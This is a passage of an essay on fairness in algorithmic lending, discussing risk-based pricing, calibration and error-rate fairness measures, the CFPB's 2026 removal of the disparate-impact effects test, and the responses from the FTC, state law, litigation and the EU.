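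Few people accept pricing by risk without limits. US law forbids lenders to use race even where it would make their estimates more accurate, as in the fintech audit, where adding race and gender corrected the model's miscalibration. A defender of risk-based pricing who supports that ban already thinks that some accurate prices are unacceptable. She could limit the principle to risk estimated from permitted variables, but she would then need to explain why lenders may use a flexible model that can partly reconstruct race from those variables.

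There is also a case for sharing risk. The philosopher John Rawls asked what rules people would choose from behind a *veil of ignorance*, without knowing their own place in society. Suppose someone does not know which of the two borrowers she will be. The old model charges her 11.1 per cent for certain, while the new one gives her an even chance of paying 5.3 or 17.6 per cent. On average she would repay the same amount either way, so if she dislikes uncertainty, she will choose the old model.

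The mortgage simulation makes this choice harder for someone who knows only her race. With the random forest, White non-Hispanic borrowers paid slightly less on average and Black borrowers slightly more, and rates became more spread out in both groups. That gives a Black borrower two reasons to reject the forest. But approvals also rose most for Black borrowers, so one who feared refusal more than a high rate might still choose it.

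Even if everyone preferred to share the risk, doing so in a competitive market requires a rule that binds every lender, because a single lender could not keep the old price for long. A rival with the better model would offer the safer borrower 5.3 per cent, leaving the first lender with the riskier one, on whom it loses $5.56 for every $100.

### What counts as a better estimate

A model that is better on average may be worse for a particular person, as it was for the ten Reds whose unstable incomes made them look like Blues. If lenders should treat people according to their actual risk, as the model's defender holds, these borrowers have a complaint.

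Every model makes mistakes. If the errors are scattered and nobody could have predicted them, a lender can fairly argue that it did nothing wrong by relying on the best evidence it had. That defense is less convincing when the errors fall on an identifiable group of people and the lender had the data to find them.

Whether a model is "better" also depends on the measure. Brian Hedden uses a thought experiment about coins to support his view that fairness requires only calibration within each group. In a version with simple numbers, everyone holds a coin marked with its true chance of landing heads, and 100 people go into each of two rooms. In the first room, half the coins have an 80 per cent chance of heads and half have a 20 per cent chance. In the second, half have a 60 per cent chance and half have a 40 per cent chance. A predictor reads each coin and predicts heads if the chance is above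 50 per cent.

In each room, about 50 coins will land tails. The predictor wrongly predicts heads for about 10 of them in the first room and 20 in the second, so its false positive rates are 20 and 40 per cent. Yet reading the coin is as fair as any prediction could be, and nobody in the second room is treated unfairly. Hedden concludes that unequal error rates are not unfair in themselves.

Unlike the odds in the coin example, however, a loan applicant's true odds of repaying are not known to the lender. The lender has to estimate them from the data it happens to have, and calibration can hide how little the lender knows. In the thin-file example, a lender with a strict cutoff and a calibrated model refused every safe applicant with a thin file. The coin example is a good argument against treating every gap in error rates as a wrong, but it does not establish that a calibrated model is fair.

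Hellman disagrees with Hedden about what calibration is for. In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), she argues that calibration concerns what a lender should believe about an applicant, whereas fairness usually concerns what the lender does. A false positive mainly harms the applicant, and a false negative mainly harms the lender, so Hellman compares the ratio of false positives to false negatives in each group. She regards a difference between the ratios as a reason to suspect unfairness, though not as proof, because someone may have given one group's interests less weight.

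### Why no model can satisfy every measure

These measures conflict whenever groups default at different rates and the model is imperfect. Suppose a lender flags likely defaulters in two groups of 1,000 people each.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who default | 100 | 200 |
| People flagged | 120 | 240 |
| Flagged people who default | 60 | 120 |
| Flagged people who would repay | 60 | 120 |
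| Share of flags that are right | 50% | 50% |
| False negative rate | 40% (40 of 100) | 40% (80 of 200) |
| False positive rate | 6.7% (60 of 900) | 15% (120 of 800) |

A flag means the same thing in both groups, and the lender misses the same share of defaulters in each. But a member of B who would repay is more than twice as likely to be wrongly flagged. Alexandra Chouldechova published the general rule in 2017:

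false positive rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − v) / v × (1 − false negative rate)

Here p is the group's default rate and v is the share of flags that are correct. If two groups have the same v and the same false negative rate, the group with the higher p must have the higher false positive rate. In the example, the false positive rate is 0.111 × 1 × 0.6, or 6.7 per cent, for A and 0.25 × 1 × 0.6, or 15 per cent, for B. To lower B's false positive rate to 6.7 per cent with half its flags still correct, the lender would have to flag only about 107 people in B and miss 73 per cent of the group's defaulters.

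Hellman's ratio gives yet another result. Group A has 60 false positives and 40 false negatives, and group B has 120 and 80, so the ratio is 1.5 in both and gives no reason for suspicion.

Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a similar result in 2016 for models that give probabilities. If a model is calibrated for a group, its average prediction for that group equals the group's default rate, p. Let d be the average prediction for people who default and r the average for people who repay. Then

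p × d + (1 − p) × r = p

which can be rearranged as

r / (1 − d) = p / (1 − p)

The right side is 1/9 for a group with a 10 per cent default rate and 1/4 for one with a 20 per cent rate. The same d and r cannot produce both values, so the average prediction must differ between the two groups for defaulters, repayers or both. This holds unless the groups have equal default rates or the model is perfect, with d equal to 1 and r equal to 0.

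A model with calibrated probabilities can, by luck, have equal error rates for two groups at one particular cutoff, so the common summary that it cannot is slightly too strong. If the lender flagged 173 people in B, of whom 120 defaulted, B's false positive and false negative rates would equal A's. But flagged people would then have a 69 per cent risk of default in B and a 50 per cent risk in A.

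A gap in a single measure is therefore weak evidence of a wrong, since closing it will usually open a gap in another measure. But the theorems are no excuse for a new model that makes more errors about a group than the old one did, because a model can improve for each group even though the theorems rule out equality between them. A better model could cut the false positive rate from 6.7 to 4 per cent in A and from 15 to 9 per cent in B, and members of both groups would be better off, though still unequal.

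### Harm that nobody aimed at

People can be at fault for harm they did not intend if they could have foreseen it and a reasonable precaution would have prevented it. We blame a driver who changes lanes without looking and hits a cyclist, even though she didn't mean to hit anyone. Intent still affects how much blame someone deserves. A loan officer who denies people credit out of contempt also insults them, and deserves more blame than a lender that failed to check its software.

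The defender can object that nearly every change of model makes someone worse off. A lender that had to avoid every foreseeable loss to applicants could never replace a bad model, so the old one would go on wrongly refusing people. A lender with a duty to keep groups equal could also meet it by making the better-off group worse off, which helps nobody.

These are good objections to a duty to prevent all losses, but not to a duty to prevent those that are easy to avoid. Suppose Group A's approval rate is 70 per cent under each of the following models.

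| Model | Defaults per 10,000 loans | Group B applicants approved |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 100 | 60% |
| New model | 80 | 50% |
| Variant of the new model | 81 | 57% |

The lender has a good reason to abandon the old model but hardly any reason to prefer the new model to the variant, which prevents almost as many defaults and refuses far fewer people in B. If the lender knew about the variant, or could easily have found it, members of B can fairly complain, even though nobody intended to harm them. If no such variant existed and the new model had correctly identified riskier borrowers, members of B would have a much weaker complaint against the lender. They might still have one against whoever caused their higher risk, or against a society that left them to bear it.

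### The effects test in US lending law

For almost 50 years, federal regulations allowed borrowers to make this kind of complaint against US lenders. Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1974 to ban discrimination by sex and marital status, and in 1976 extended it to race, colour, religion, national origin and age, among other grounds. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, now writes the Act's regulations, known as Regulation B.

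Discrimination law distinguishes two kinds of claim. *Disparate treatment* means treating people differently because of a protected trait, including by deliberately using a proxy, as in redlining. *Disparate impact* means that a neutral practice disproportionately harms a protected group without sufficient justification, whatever anyone intended. The Supreme Court first accepted disparate impact claims in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, a 1971 employment case, and regulators added them to Regulation B in 1977 as the "effects test".

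According to the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), the effects test applied to a practice with a disproportionately negative impact on a protected group. The lender could justify the practice by a legitimate business need, unless less harmful means could reasonably meet that need just as well. Lawyers call such means a *less discriminatory alternative*.

In the example of the three models, members of B could point out that the new model widened the gap in approvals from 10 to 20 points. The lender would answer that it needs to predict default. A court would then have to decide whether the variant, with 81 defaults per 10,000 loans, serves that need "as well" as the new model, with 80. The wording doesn't specify how to weigh defaults against approvals.

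The effects test could apply to both main kinds of loss. New errors about a group serve no business need, so a lender would struggle to justify them if it could correct them cheaply. More accurate sorting does serve a business need, so it would pass unless someone found a good alternative. The test did not require a new model to leave every group as well off as the old one had. The old model was relevant only as a possible alternative, and if it was much less accurate, it would rarely have served the lender's need as well.

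### The rule of April 2026

On 22 April 2026, the CFPB issued a rule, effective 21 July, that removed the effects test from Regulation B. The regulation now states that the Act does not provide for the test. Neutral criteria can still be illegal if they are proxies "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals" because of a protected trait. A lender that chooses ZIP codes to exclude Black applicants therefore remains liable, but a lender does not appear to be liable if its random forest partly reconstructs race without anyone intending it.

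The CFPB relies mainly on the wording of the credit act. In a 2015 housing case, *Inclusive Communities*, the Supreme Court held that discrimination laws cover disparate impact when their text refers to the consequences of actions and not just to motives, provided this fits the law's purpose. It found such a reference in the Fair Housing Act, which makes it illegal to refuse to sell or rent a home, or "otherwise make unavailable" a home, because of race. The credit act contains no comparable phrase. The regulators who adopted the effects test in 1977 relied on reports by congressional committees, which the CFPB considers too weak to support the test.

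The CFPB also argues that the test works against the Act's purpose. A lender that fears liability may consider race when designing its policies, or give up a policy that would have expanded credit. Balancing outcomes by race could also conflict with the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, and the CFPB says its reading of the Act avoids that question.

The CFPB received about 64,500 comments on its proposal, most of them opposed, and adopted it without substantive changes. Opponents read the Act as covering unintentional discrimination too. It bans discrimination "on the basis of" protected traits, a phrase the Supreme Court had used in *Griggs* three years before Congress passed the Act. A 1976 Senate report stated that courts could "look at the effects of a creditor's practices". The Act also requires courts to consider how far a violation was intentional when they set punitive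 damages, which would be odd if every violation were intentional. The CFPB replies that intent comes in degrees, from recklessness to deliberate purpose.

The opponents' best precedent is a different part of *Inclusive Communities*, where the Supreme Court also accepted disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act's section on mortgage lending. Like the credit act, that section bans discrimination without mentioning effects. The CFPB answers that the Court explained its reading of the section only briefly, and that a related exemption in the same section made sense only if the section covered disparate impact. The credit act's lack of effects wording is a real difficulty for the opponents, but the mortgage section shows that such wording need not appear in the ban itself.

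The Supreme Court has never decided whether the credit act allows disparate-impact claims, and earlier rulings by lower courts do little to settle the question. The CFPB counts two federal appeals courts that accepted such claims, though the Supreme Court later vacated one of those decisions on other grounds, and two that assumed without deciding that the claims were possible.

### Algorithms under the new rule

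The new wording sets no separate standard for algorithms, but the CFPB deleted a warning in the official commentary that neutral factors in credit scoring systems could be challenged under the effects test. Many opponents of the change had argued that the test matters most for automated models, where intent is hardest to prove. The CFPB replied that disparate-impact liability may burden AI developers and users, and so impede models that could expand access to credit.

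In its cost-benefit analysis, the CFPB expects lenders to "experiment more with risk-based pricing and automated underwriting" and perhaps to adopt new modelling techniques and data sources. It also expects them to spend less on testing and auditing models for disparate impact and on evaluating alternative lending strategies, which are the checks that would reveal a less harmful variant. The CFPB acknowledges that some consumers may be more likely to be refused credit or to pay higher prices, but says it lacks the data to estimate how many.

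The CFPB expects both the savings and the harm to be limited, because other laws still prohibit disparate impact. One commenter said it was inconsistent to predict benefits from changes in lenders' behaviour while playing down the harm from those changes. The CFPB responded that lenders could save money on things such as examinations without changing their practices. That is true of some savings, but a lender that saves money by no longer looking for alternatives also exposes borrowers to harm it might have found and avoided.

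A rule that bases liability on intent also gives lenders less reason to measure their models' effects on each group, because measuring brings little legal protection and the results could embarrass them. Some will measure the effects anyway, to find good borrowers they wrongly refuse or because other laws give them a reason to.

### What other laws still cover

The Fair Housing Act still allows disparate-impact claims about mortgages, home-equity loans and home-improvement loans, according to *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* by the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group that opposes the CFPB's rule. In January 2026, the US housing department proposed to repeal its own disparate-impact regulation, but the repeal would not overturn the Supreme Court's reading of the statute.

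A mortgage lender that replaced a logistic regression with a random forest could still face a federal disparate-impact claim under the Fair Housing Act, but that act generally does not cover credit cards, car loans or personal loans. For the personal loans in the fintech audit, a borrower would have to persuade a court to reject the CFPB's reading of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, or rely on state law.

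Protection varies by state. The NCLC considers the laws of California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York strong, and New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders that credit decisions with a disparate impact may be unlawful there. Orrick's *Illinois expands state disparate-impact liability to lending and credit decisions* (2026) describes a law that the governor of Illinois signed on 31 July. The law applies a version of the test that the CFPB has abandoned. From 1 January 2027, lenders in Illinois may not use criteria for loans or credit cards that have discriminatory effects, unless the criteria are necessary for a substantial and legitimate interest that no other suitable practice could serve.

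California chose inspections through its bill AB 801, which became law on 30 September 2026. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 801 (Bonta)* (2026) describes a version that required the state's financial regulator to examine banks, credit unions and mortgage lenders at least every four years for compliance with discrimination laws. The bill's author, Mia Bonta, said it would fill the gap left by the federal government, in a statement published by the Greenlining Institute, an advocacy group. Examinations could uncover harm that borrowers cannot see, since an applicant rarely knows how a model treated anyone else. How much they uncover will depend on whether examiners compare models and outcomes or only review lenders' written policies.

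### The Federal Trade Commission and the courts

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which also enforces the credit act against some lenders, sided with the CFPB on 7 August 2026, according to the date given in Husch Blackwell's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact and "Unfair Discrimination" Enforcement*. The FTC announced, by a vote of 2–0, that it would no longer bring any disparate-impact claims, though it will continue to pursue intentional discrimination by lenders. It also agreed to relax obligations from three earlier settlements involving car dealers.

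The *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and “Unfair Discrimination” Claims* argues that almost any policy affects groups differently, so businesses can protect themselves only by balancing outcomes by race. The first claim is largely correct, which is why the effects test considered business need and alternatives as well as unequal effects. The FTC replies that the business-need defence often gives little protection in practice. If so, courts or regulators could make the defence clearer without abandoning the test.

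The FTC also criticises inferring race from surnames and addresses. This concern is reasonable. Coots and colleagues note that errors in the method can hide real gaps, and Blattner and Nelson's check against self-reported race suggests that the errors may sometimes exaggerate them. But the concern is a reason to collect better data.

Two lawsuits challenge the CFPB's rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations sued in Washington, D.C., on 27 May 2026. The Alliance warns that the rule will increase the risk from lenders' policies and algorithms. According to the Consumer Finance Monitor, a legal blog, the plaintiffs did not ask the court to suspend the rule while the case continues, and the two sides will exchange arguments until 12 January 2027. The blog expects the case to reach the Supreme Court, whose conservative majority may well agree with the CFPB.

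The National Urban League and an association of community development organisations filed the other case in Massachusetts on 29 October. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that they also object to new limits on programmes for disadvantaged borrowers and to the narrowing of the ban on discouraging people from applying. Neither case had led to a reported decision on the rule's validity by early December 2026, so lenders have to follow it for now. But the CFPB's interpretation will not bind the courts, because the Supreme Court held in 2024 that judges must decide for themselves what a statute means.

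### Credit scoring in the European Union

The European Union requires more checks in advance. Its AI Act classifies most systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Their developers must examine the training data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, whether or not anyone intended them. Under strict conditions, developers may process data on ethnicity to detect and correct such biases, whereas US providers of personal loans generally have no such data.

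These requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them for systems such as credit scoring, until 2 December 2027 at the latest. The AI Act does not itself prohibit a model that raises one group's prices. Whether such a model is lawful depends mainly on older EU equality laws, which ban indirect discrimination by race or sex in access to services unless the provider can show that the practice is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim.
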